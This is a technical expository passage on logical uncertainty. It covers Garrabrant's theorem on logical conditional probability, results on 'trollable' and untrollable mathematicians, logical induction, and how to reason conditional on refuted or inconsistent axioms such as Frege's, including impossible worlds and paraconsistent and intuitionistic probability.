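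Demski's own prior, which draws sentences at random and keeps those consistent with the ones already kept, shows how this can happen. Suppose the process draws only from A, "not A", B and "not B", each with the same chance. Without axioms, all four combinations have probability 1/4. Conditioning on "A or B" removes one combination and gives each of the others 1/3. But if "A or B" is an axiom from the start, "A and B" gets only 1/4, because the process must first draw A or B (chance 1/2) and then draw the other one before its negation (also 1/2). If it draws "not A" first, the axiom implies B, and if it draws "not B" first, the axiom implies A.

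One could avoid the difference by defining the prior for each finite set of axioms as the original prior conditional on those axioms. Demski thinks this misses the point, because a program that approximates the prior still has to change its estimates when it finds a proof, and this change did not look like conditioning in any of their proposals.

Demski connects the problem with Paul Christiano's "paradox of ignorance". Suppose a generalization about numbers is true but PA cannot prove it, and a machine checks one case after another, taking longer for larger numbers. A powerful reasoner has already proved the first million cases, so it learns nothing from the machine's first million reports. A weak reasoner can treat each report as new evidence and may become confident of the generalization sooner. The paradox disappears if proving a case raises the probability of the generalization as much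 as hearing about it from the machine would. This is a reason to want updates on proofs to be Bayesian, but he warns that making them so is harder than it sounds.

*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* argues that belief in a generalization should not depend on the order in which someone learns the facts. It suggests measuring each fact's contribution by averaging over every possible order, which treats all the facts equally. However, even ten facts have 3,628,800 orders to average over.

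### Garrabrant's theorem

Conditioning on axioms has a limit that no choice of prior can remove. Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, considers a function that takes any consistent theory T and any sentence s and returns a probability P(s | T). He calls the function coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. If T proves that exactly one of s₁, …, sₖ is true, then P(s₁ | T) + … + P(sₖ | T) = 1.
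2. P(s and r | T) = P(r | T) × P(s | T ∪ {r}), where T ∪ {r} is T with r as an additional axiom.
3. P(s | R ∪ T) ≥ P(s | R) whenever all of T follows from s. Here R is any other theory, and R ∪ T combines the two.

The first condition gives the ordinary laws of probability. The second makes adding an axiom equivalent to conditioning on it, so it rules out the difference between 1/3 and 1/4 in the example above. The third means that learning consequences of s, even infinitely many, never makes s less probable.

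Garrabrant proves that no coherent function can meet the natural further requirement that P(s | T) = 1 only when T proves s.

Suppose one could. Take a sentence s that logic alone neither proves nor refutes, so that its probability is above 0 and below 1, and let T₀ be the theory with no axioms. To get from Tₙ to Tₙ₊₁, choose a sentence r such that Tₙ proves neither s → r nor s → not r. By the first condition,

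P(s and r | Tₙ) + P(s and not r | Tₙ) = P(s | Tₙ).

At least one of the two terms on the left is therefore no more than half of P(s | Tₙ). Suppose it is the one with r (otherwise, use "not r" instead). Add s → r as the new axiom. "s and (s → r)" is equivalent to "s and r", while "not s and (s → r)" is equivalent to "not s". The second condition therefore gives

P(s and r | Tₙ) = P(s → r | Tₙ) × P(s | Tₙ₊₁),

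P(not s | Tₙ) = P(s → r | Tₙ) × P(not s | Tₙ₊₁).

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

P(s | Tₙ₊₁) / P(not s | Tₙ₊₁) = P(s and r | Tₙ) / P(not s | Tₙ) ≤ ½ × P(s | Tₙ) / P(not s | Tₙ).

So each new implication at least halves the odds on s. If the odds start even, they are at most 1 to 1,024 after ten implications.

Let T∞ contain all the implications from every step. If s is false, every implication s → r is true, so "not s" proves all of T∞. By the third condition, "not s" must be at least as probable given T∞ as given any Tₙ. Since its probability given Tₙ approaches 1, its probability given T∞ is exactly 1.

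But T∞ does not prove "not s". A proof would use only finitely many of the implications, so some Tₙ would already refute s. That cannot happen, because the r chosen at each step is consistent with s and everything before it. The function therefore gives probability 1 to a sentence that T∞ does not prove, which contradicts the assumption.

The halving in this proof comes from rescaling. Under transfer, s would keep its probability throughout. The decline is less strange than it looks, because after ten implications s implies answers to ten further questions, and the construction always used the answer that was no more probable than its opposite given s. Guessing ten fair coin tosses correctly is just as improbable. A commenter called orthonormal similarly observed that the construction accumulates infinite evidence against s, and was therefore not dismayed that conditioning on an arbitrary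 theory can lead to probability 1.

### Which infinite theories matter?

Garrabrant left it as an open problem whether the theorem holds without the third condition. In the comments, Charlie Steiner showed how to derive that condition from the other two. If s proves T, then "s and T" is equivalent to s, and the second condition gives

P(s | R ∪ T) = P(s | R) / P(T | R) ≥ P(s | R).

Garrabrant replied that this works when T is finite, but that the proof needs the condition to get from Tₙ to the infinite theory T∞. The first two conditions relate only theories that differ by finitely many axioms, so applying them repeatedly never reaches T∞. Steiner answered that one could also require P(T∞ | T₀) to be at most P(Tₙ | T₀), since P(s | T∞) already takes an infinite theory as input. This requirement is reasonable, but it is an extra condition, and Garrabrant suspected that some such condition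 was unavoidable.

Steiner also noticed that Garrabrant's requirement conflicts with the Gaifman condition, under which all the instances of a generalization together give it probability 1 even when they do not prove it. Both have some appeal, because the Gaifman condition lets a person learn a general law from its instances, and Garrabrant's requirement keeps them from becoming certain of anything without a proof.

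János Kramár questioned whether T∞ matters. He did not think a good conditional probability must work for every set of sentences, including sets that no program can list. At each step, the construction of T∞ compares two of the function's probabilities to decide whether to add s → r or s → not r. If no program can make all these comparisons, probably no program can list T∞.

Benya Fallenstein replied with a version in which those comparisons are the only obstacle. It adds a new symbol Q to the language of arithmetic, with no axioms about it, and uses Q(0) as s and Q(1), Q(2), Q(3) and so on as the r's. Any assignment of truth values to these sentences is consistent, so finding a suitable r is easy, and a program that could calculate the function's probabilities for them could list T∞. Fallenstein found this worrying because a useful theory of logical uncertainty should handle computations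 that take more resources than the reasoner's own probability estimates, but also thought it made the problem look like one of self-reference, since T∞ depends on the probabilities of the reasoner who is supposed to condition on it.

Kramár's objection explains why the theorem is compatible with logical induction. By Theorem 4.6.3, the limiting prices of a logical inductor give positive probability to every consistent theory that a program can list. Suppose we carry out Garrabrant's construction using the limiting prices of an inductor with only pure logic in its background. If a program could list T∞, a program could also list T∞ together with s, which is consistent. The probability of s and the first n implications would then stay above some fixed ε. But each step of the construction at least halves this probability, so no program can list T∞.

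A logical inductor can therefore give s probability 0 conditional on a theory that does not refute s, but only if no program can list that theory. This does not affect PA or ZFC, since a program can list each of them.

### True proofs in a misleading order

Even theorems of PA can mislead a reasoner with a computable prior. In *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2*, Demski describes a reasoner who starts by giving every sentence a probability of 1/2, independently of the others, and rules out combinations of truth values as proofs arrive. Suppose this reasoner learns that Goldbach's conjecture implies "Goldbach's conjecture or ψ", for some unrelated sentence ψ. This rules out half of the cases in which the conjecture is true, so its odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2. A proof that "Goldbach's conjecture and ψ" implies the conjecture doubles its odds. Since there are infinitely many choices of ψ, someone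 who supplies only such trivial proofs can make the reasoner nearly certain that the conjecture is true or nearly certain that it is false.

That prior obviously encodes too little knowledge, but *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that better ones have the same weakness. The "troll" chooses which proofs to show a mathematician but never lies. The simplest version of the result, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, applies to any computable prior that follows the logic of "and", "or" and "not", gives every theorem of PA a probability above 0, and is updated by conditioning on each theorem the troll proves. For any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can find theorems of PA that push the probability of x as low or as high as they like.

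Some theorem t must have P(t | x) of at most 1/2. Otherwise, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refuted sentence a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the theorems of PA from the sentences PA refutes, which is impossible. (If the program can calculate P only approximately, a threshold such as 0.6 works instead, and the odds fall a little more slowly.)

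Since t is a theorem, so is x → t. Conditioning on x → t removes the cases in which x is true and t is false. These make up at least half of the probability of x, so the odds on x fall by at least half. The troll can then repeat this with another theorem of the same kind. To make x more probable, the troll uses "not x" in place of x.

The implication x → t is not real evidence against x, because t already follows from PA. A mathematician who had already proved t would learn nothing about x from the implication. One who hasn't proved t treats it as a doubtful consequence of x and so loses confidence in x, just as someone might lose confidence in the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox.

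Demski had hoped to avoid such problems by having the mathematician condition on "PA proves t" instead of t. He assumed that the mathematician believes whatever PA proves. Such a reasoner would respond to each proof as it had planned to before seeing it. But a troll can mislead this mathematician too. If PA refutes x, it also proves x → y for every y, so learning that PA proves x → y can't count against PA refuting x. If PA does not refute x, then a proof of x → y means that PA does not refute y either. Demski shows that there is always a theorem y for which the mathematician finds this at most 50% likely. Learning that PA proves x → y therefore at least halves the odds that x is irrefutable. Repeating this can bring those odds arbitrarily close to zero, and the probability of x falls with them because x can never be more probable than "x is irrefutable".

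So an entailment sentence like Garber's does not solve the problem by itself. It helped the chemist, who could judge how likely the proof was if the laws are false. In Demski's model, the mathematician is certain that PA proves x → y whenever it refutes x, so the new proof always favours the possibility that PA refutes x. Demski later wrote in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* that this model of a reasoner with limited resources, which uses the provability logic GLS, was highly questionable.

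The troll doesn't have to be clever either. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski sketches a proof that the troll can simply go through all the theorems y₁, y₂, y₃, … of PA in any order and show that x implies each one. The mathematician may soon expect each new proof with high probability, so that each one changes the odds only slightly, but many small changes can add up. If the odds are multiplied by 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, the factors approach 1, yet after n steps the odds are only 1/(n + 1) of what they were.

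The mathematician can't prevent this by expecting the proofs more confidently. If the product of the factors stayed above 0, a program drawing theories at random from the prior would have some chance of drawing x together with all the implications, and hence all the theorems of PA. It would then have a positive chance of producing a complete consistent extension of PA, which is impossible for any program. The universal semimeasure M failed for the same reason. The only theorems that are harmless are those the mathematician has already proved by the time the troll presents them.

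Demski worries more about mathematicians misleading themselves than about malicious colleagues. Anyone looking for proofs has to look in some order, and a bad order could have the same effect as a troll. Even when PA eventually settles x, the mathematician's beliefs could be badly wrong until then.

In a discussion at MIRI, someone suggested that the mistake is to ignore how one came to see a proof. Seeing 20 blue balls from a pit will lead a person to different conclusions depending on whether someone picked them at random or looked for blue ones. Likewise, a mathematician who expects a troll to show mostly evidence against x should discount that evidence, but Demski had not found a good way to model this.

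### Eisenstat's prior

*The Two-Update Problem, Part 3* describes several other priors that Demski and Garrabrant had already tried and that might make updating on proofs Bayesian. One used programs that list sentences in any order. Some of these programs never list either X or "not X", so the probabilities of the two add up to less than 1. Drawing several programs fixes this but brings back the difference between adding an axiom and conditioning on it. Another prior used programs that may revise their answers a limited number of times, but Demski did not know whether a computer could still approximate the resulting probabilities after conditioning on logic.

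In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a prior that converges and that no troll can push arbitrarily far. *An Untrollable Mathematician*, which Demski based largely on Eisenstat's notes, describes it. Like Demski's 2012 prior, it draws an endless sequence of sentences from a fixed distribution, μ, which gives every sentence some chance, but it rejects only sentences that contradict earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

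Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which the reasoner learns things. When someone proves t, the reasoner conditions on "the next sentence in the sequence is t", not just on "t is true". This is still ordinary conditioning, but it uses more information.

Suppose μ gives x and "not x" a chance of 0.01 each. As long as neither contradicts what the reasoner has learned, x could always be the next sentence drawn, so its probability is at least 0.01. The same holds for "not x", so the probability of x is at most 0.99. A troll who proves x → t₁, x → t₂ and so on can still make x less probable, because drawing "not t₁" or "not t₂" before x now rules x out. But the chances of drawing these sentences add up to at most 1, so the troll can never reduce the probability of x to 0.

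A program can calculate these probabilities to any accuracy. It can use truth tables to check whether a finite set of sentences is consistent in the required sense, and the process is practically certain to draw either x or "not x" eventually.

The probabilities also converge as the reasoner learns more theorems, even for sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. To see why, take such a sentence x and a finite set of other sentences that will also stay undecided, large enough that the process will almost certainly draw x or "not x" before any undecided sentence outside the set. Eventually the reasoner has learned every logical relation between these sentences that it will ever learn. Later theorems can affect the probability of x only through sentences outside the set, so they hardly change it.

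Unlike in the example with two infinite families of axioms, the limit here depends only on which theorems the reasoner eventually learns, not on the order in which it learns them. If these include every theorem of PA, the limit is a coherent assignment over PA.

But the bounds are very weak for most sentences. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn explanation of the result, points out that the probabilities in μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a probability in μ above any given level. Fewer than 100 can have one above 0.01, and the guarantee allows the probability of any other sentence to swing between 0.01 and 0.99. The comment adds that mathematics contains infinite families of very similar sentences, such as the instances of induction, and that protecting only a few of them seems unnatural.

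The prior also doesn't address the point about the balls in the pit. However many proofs a troll has selected, the reasoner still expects the next sentence to come from μ. The reasoner resists the troll because x always has a fixed chance of coming next, not because it recognises what the troll is doing. A reply to another comment calls this "a bit cheaty".

A reasoner with this prior also learns little from patterns. The rules for "and", "or" and "not" establish almost no connection between one instance of induction and another, so accepting a million of them gives the reasoner hardly any reason to expect the next. A theory with infinitely many axioms can have a positive probability only if accepting enough of them makes the rest almost certain. PA as a whole therefore gets probability zero unless μ happens to give its axioms heavy weight. The reasoner can still learn the axioms one at a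 time, but it can't start with some confidence in PA as a whole and revise it.

A logical inductor gives PA a positive probability, and its prices converge whatever order the theorems arrive in. The illustrated version still calls logical induction the "gold standard" for this reason, while noting that it is not exactly Bayesian. After a new proof, a logical inductor sets new prices rather than conditioning on the proof. These prices must keep efficient traders from exploiting the market in the long run, which allows almost any price on a given day. If the chemist's probabilities came from such a market, the price of the laws on the day after the proof could be 0.71, 0.80 or some other number.

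## Axioms that are refuted, inconsistent or part of logic itself

If the background theory Γ refutes an axiom ψ, then for every φ, the probabilities that a logical inductor over Γ assigns to ψ and to "φ and ψ" both go to 0. The limiting conditional probability of φ given ψ is then 0/0, which Garrabrant and colleagues set to 1 by convention. As a result, φ and "not φ" both have probability 1 conditional on ψ.

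These conditional prices still technically form a logical inductor over Γ plus ψ, but this guarantees nothing about them. Since Γ plus ψ is inconsistent, after some day no assignment of true and false fits everything proved so far. A trader's profit counts only in assignments that fit, so no profit counts after that day and no trader can exploit the market. Even a market that priced every sentence at 30 cents forever would be a logical inductor over Γ plus ψ.

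People can give sensible answers about what would follow from a refuted statement. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, a mathematician asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false would have mentioned elliptic curves without a property called modularity. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of the theorem in 1994, which showed that assuming it false leads to a contradiction. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the answer should now include 1 = 2, but the earlier answer still seems better.

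### Starting from a weaker background

The simplest fix is to remove from the background whatever refutes the axiom. A geometer who takes all of Euclid's axioms as background can't usefully suppose that the parallel postulate is false. If the background contains only the other axioms, the denial of the postulate is consistent with them, and a logical inductor gives it a positive limiting probability. Conditional on that denial, the probability is 1 that the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and 0 that they add up to exactly 180.

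The same repair works in set theory. Someone whose background theory is ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis can go back to ZFC and condition on the hypothesis being false. To suppose that the axiom of choice is false, they can go back to ZF, which is ZFC without that axiom. If ZF is consistent, the failure of choice is compatible both with Banach and Tarski's doubling of the ball and with its impossibility, so the probability of the doubling, conditional on the failure of choice, is strictly between 0 and 1 in the limit.

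Repairing the background means giving up more of it when the refuted axiom conflicts with a large part of it. To suppose that Fermat's last theorem is false, a number theorist needs a background too weak to prove it. In 1964 John Shepherdson studied a fragment of PA that allows induction only for properties one can state without "every" or "some". This fragment can't prove Fermat's theorem even for cubes, but it also can't prove that √2 is irrational. With this background, the irrationality of √2 would no longer be certain conditional on a counterexample to Fermat. The connection with elliptic curves would also be lost, because its proof needs much stronger mathematics. The number theorist could add the connection to the background as an assumption, but would then be assuming the answer instead of calculating it.

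### Frege's axioms

Removing axioms doesn't help when logic alone refutes the condition. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a work that derived arithmetic from what he took to be principles of logic. One of them implied, roughly, that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. In June 1902 Russell wrote to him about the property of not being a member of itself. Frege's principle implies that there is a set R of all sets with this property, but then R is a member of itself exactly when it isn't.

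The contradiction doesn't depend on any facts about sets, since the same reasoning shows that no villager shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves. First-order logic therefore refutes the claim that R exists, so the claim's limiting probability is 0 even if the background contains only logic.

A logical inductor allows a weaker background than first-order logic. Its definition includes only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and the deductive process has to supply the rules for "every" and "some". If a designer leaves those out, the inductor treats "there is a set whose members are exactly the sets that are not members of themselves" as a unit without internal structure, like "it will rain", and gives it a positive limiting probability. But then nothing about the set's members follows from the sentence. If the designer also conditions on the missing rules, the whole condition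 is contradictory again and its probability goes to 0.

Logicians have instead looked for a consistent part of Frege's system. He used the faulty axiom mainly to derive what is now called Hume's principle, that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when one can pair off the Fs with the Gs. This principle is consistent if standard axioms for the whole and real numbers are, and it is enough for Frege's derivation of arithmetic. Conditioning on it gives sensible answers about numbers, but those answers are no longer conditional on Frege's own axioms.

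### Before anyone finds the contradiction

For nine years, readers of Frege could reasonably expect his axioms to imply "2 + 2 = 4" and not "2 + 2 = 5". A logical inductor can have similar expectations, because it may give an inconsistent axiom a probability well above 0 until the deductive process refutes it. During that time, the ratio that gives probabilities conditional on the axiom is defined. Garrabrant and colleagues think these conditional probabilities are likely to be reasonable if the refutation takes a long time, but they have not proved this.

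Traders have little power to correct such probabilities. They correct conditional prices with bets that lapse if ψ is false, so they break even on these bets once the deductive process refutes ψ. Any profit they could make before then is finite, which the logical induction criterion permits.

The ratio also becomes unstable as the price of ψ falls, because small errors in the prices then change it much more. This can happen long before anyone finds a contradiction, since a logical inductor can learn to give refutable sentences low prices before their refutations appear, just as it can learn to give theorems high prices before their proofs appear. So a correctly low price for the axiom may make the probabilities conditional on it useless.

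Garber's separate sentence for entailment doesn't help here. A reader could reasonably give "Frege's axioms entail that 2 + 2 = 5" a probability near 0 before Russell's letter, but had to give it probability 1 afterwards, because inconsistent axioms entail everything in classical logic.

### Impossible worlds

Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, argues that people need to reason about theories that could not possibly be true, and are good at it. If mathematical truths are necessary, as Nolan believes, then at least one side in a dispute over the continuum hypothesis accepts something that could not have been true. Yet each side can work out what would be the case if its opponents were right. Philosophers often describe possibilities as possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, and Nolan adds impossible worlds, which are ways things could not be.

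Nolan rejects one argument for impossible worlds. Some people think that proofs by contradiction require them, because otherwise one could go from the premises to "the moon is made of green cheese" and from there to the desired conclusion. He replies that each step of a good proof is obviously valid, and the step to green cheese isn't obviously valid.

Assigning probabilities in disputes over the continuum hypothesis doesn't require impossible worlds either. It is enough to start from weaker background assumptions and condition on each rival theory, even if one of them could not have been true. Frege's axioms are a harder case.

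*Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, reviews models in which an impossible world is a list of the sentences that count as true there, and the list need not obey logic. Suppose the worlds that include Frege's axioms have a total weight of 0.01. If, among these, the worlds that include "2 + 2 = 4" have a weight of 0.0099 and those that include "2 + 2 = 5" have a weight of 0.0001, then the two sentences have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 conditional on Frege's axioms. A reader in 1900 might have given similar figures, and Russell's letter showing that the axioms are inconsistent would not make these probabilities undefined.

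This freedom also allows almost any other figures. Halpern and Pucella point out that the probabilities of φ and "not φ" can add up to more or less than 1, and that the only constraint left is that each lies between 0 and 1. They also review a proof that, for any finite list of sentences, some model contains an agent who knows exactly those sentences. This agent considers only one world possible, an impossible one where just the listed sentences are true. Requiring the agent to also consider at least one logically possible world rules out knowledge of a contradiction, but it doesn't constrain probabilities conditional on Frege's axioms, because the axioms hold only in impossible worlds. So the approach can represent the opinion that "2 + 2 = 4" is more likely than "2 + 2 = 5" given Frege's axioms, but it gives no reason to prefer that opinion to the opposite one.

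Impossible worlds may also seem metaphysically extravagant. David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as this one, and that the blue swans in them are literally blue swans. If an impossible world literally contained something both a swan and not a swan, a contradiction would be true. Nolan answers that most philosophers who use possible worlds don't face this problem, because they don't believe that merely possible talking donkeys literally talk. Anyone who uses the worlds only to calculate probabilities can treat them as lists of sentences.

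Timothy Williamson doesn't think there is a problem to solve. He defends the traditional view that every conditional with an impossible antecedent is true, and says some of them seem false because we use a rule of thumb that works only for possible suppositions. On this view, the convention of giving everything probability 1 is close to right. Francesco Berto and three co-authors replied to him in 2018, and work on such conditionals continues, for instance in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

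### Logics that tolerate contradictions

One can also weaken the logic used with Frege's axioms. In classical logic, a contradiction proves any statement q in two steps. From p one can infer "p or q", and from "p or q" together with "not p" one can infer q. A paraconsistent logic blocks this argument, usually by rejecting the second step.

Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, use a definition of probability that works for any relation of entailment. It has four conditions:

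- a sentence that entails everything has probability 0;
- a sentence that everything entails has probability 1;
- if φ entails ψ, then P(φ) is at most P(ψ);
- P(φ) + P(ψ) = P(φ or ψ) + P(φ and ψ).

With classical entailment, these give the ordinary laws of probability. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction need not entail everything, so its probability can be above 0. Let r be the sentence "R is a member of itself". Conditional on Frege's axioms, r, "not r" and "r and not r" can all have probability 1 while "2 + 2 = 5" has probability 0.01. The fourth condition holds because both sides equal 2.

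These probabilities are better constrained than those over arbitrary impossible worlds, because they still conform to every entailment of the weaker logic. But that logic lacks inferences that ordinary reasoning depends on. Since A → φ is equivalent to "not A, or φ", inferring φ from A and A → φ requires the step that is invalid in that logic. So a chemist who accepted the laws and the conditional could no longer conclude that the molecules bind.

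Frege's axioms also imply falsehoods without any use of "not". Let C be the set of all x such that if x is a member of itself, then 2 + 2 = 5. Suppose C is a member of itself. Then it satisfies the condition, so 2 + 2 = 5. So if C is a member of itself, then 2 + 2 = 5, which is the condition for C to be a member of itself. Therefore C is a member of itself, and 2 + 2 = 5. This argument is a version of Curry's paradox, and blocking it requires restricting the rules for "if" as well. Nolan thinks that the need to reason about impossibilities is no reason to change logic, since we can use impossible worlds for such reasoning and keep classical logic.

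### If logic itself is only probable

A person who can suppose that classical logic is wrong can presumably also doubt it. The objection that common_law raised in 2014 applies most directly to this kind of doubt. Suppose someone is 99% sure that modus ponens is valid and wants to lower their confidence in a conclusion accordingly. They need the laws of probability to calculate by how much, but they doubt those laws too, and allowing for that doubt takes another calculation with the same laws. Unlike Hume's regress, which threatened to reduce a belief a little with each check, this one threatens even the first calculation, because the person seems to need a justified trust in the rules before using them.

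One response is that nobody really doubts the laws of logic, because, as W. V. Quine held, a person who appears to reject one has merely changed the subject. Nolan agrees that this sometimes happens, but thinks that classical logicians and intuitionists, for example, do disagree about what "not" allows one to infer. Intuitionists don't accept "p or not p" in general because, roughly, they require a proof of p or a proof of "not p" before asserting it.

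Jehle and Weatherson show how to represent someone who can't decide between the two. Let P₁ be the person's probabilities on the assumption that classical logic is right, P₂ their probabilities on the assumption that intuitionistic logic is right, and x their confidence in classical logic. Their overall probability for φ is

P(φ) = x × P₁(φ) + (1 − x) × P₂(φ).

For instance, if x is 0.95 and P₂("p or not p") is 0.2, then "p or not p" has a probability of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96. This person's probability for it can't fall below 0.95, even though some intuitionistic probability functions assign it 0.

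Jehle and Weatherson prove that such a mixture obeys the intuitionistic version of the four conditions, because averaging preserves equations and inequalities, and every intuitionistic entailment also holds in classical logic. Anyone with the slightest doubt about classical logic should therefore follow intuitionistic probability theory. They call it "wildly implausible" that rationality requires absolute certainty that classical logic is correct.

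Even a small doubt can change how evidence affects probabilities. In classical probability, learning A never raises the probability of A → φ, because P(A → φ) is at least P(φ | A). In intuitionistic probability it can, as Jehle and Weatherson show with a model of three states of information. Neither A nor φ is established in the first state, which can develop into either of the others. Both hold in the second, and only A holds in the third. In intuitionistic logic, A → φ holds in a state only if φ holds in every state it can develop into where A holds (counting the state itself), so here it holds only in the second. Suppose the first state has a weight of 0.9, the second 0.1 and the third 0. Then A → φ starts with a probability of 0.1, and learning A raises it to 1.

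This model shows that doubt about logic need not make probability theory unusable, but it moves the regress without ending it. The person is still certain of every inference that is valid in both logics. Adding more logics would leave fewer certain inferences, but the averaging would still rely on arithmetic and the four conditions, which the person in the model doesn't doubt. Nolan notes that classical logicians can study rival logics comfortably as long as they do so in a classical metalanguage, the language they use to describe the formal systems, and the same is true of someone who calculates a mixture.

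The weight x also needs a basis, but it is unclear what would count as evidence for a principle of logic, as alex_zag_al conceded in 2014. The strongest reply of this kind is that one shouldn't demand a probability for logic until somebody explains what would raise or lower it. Arithmetic supports this reply. Heyting arithmetic, the intuitionistic version of PA, proves every Π₂ statement that PA proves, so the two systems agree on a large class of claims about what programs do. Running programs to check those claims therefore doesn't change x. In 1968 Hilary Putnam argued that quantum mechanics is evidence against the classical rule for inferring "(p and q) or (p and r)" from "p and (q or r)", but he won few supporters. Even if someone found good evidence, they would need some logic to work out how strongly it favoured one side. The reply gives a reason to postpone the question, but it doesn't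 explain what entitles anyone to calculate in the meantime.

A better answer comes from a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles wants a tortoise to accept an argument. Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, so the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise accepts both premises but not yet the conclusion. Achilles asks it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise agrees, then points out that it now needs a fourth premise linking those three to the conclusion. The tortoise can ask for another premise however many Achilles writes down.

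The usual lesson is that a rule of inference is not another premise. A person has to follow the rule to infer a conclusion, and believing a sentence that describes the rule is not enough. The regress about probable logic repeats the tortoise's demand by assuming that a reasoner must be certain a rule is valid before using it. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly without storing the claim that its method is correct. Similarly, a logical inductor computes its prices the same way whatever price it gives sentences about its own program. A person can therefore use modus ponens to complete a deduction while giving "modus ponens is valid" a probability of 0.99.

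This explains how a deduction can end, so it answers the regress as common_law stated it. It doesn't show that the rule is good. A gambler who always bets on red after a run of black also follows a rule without holding it as a premise.
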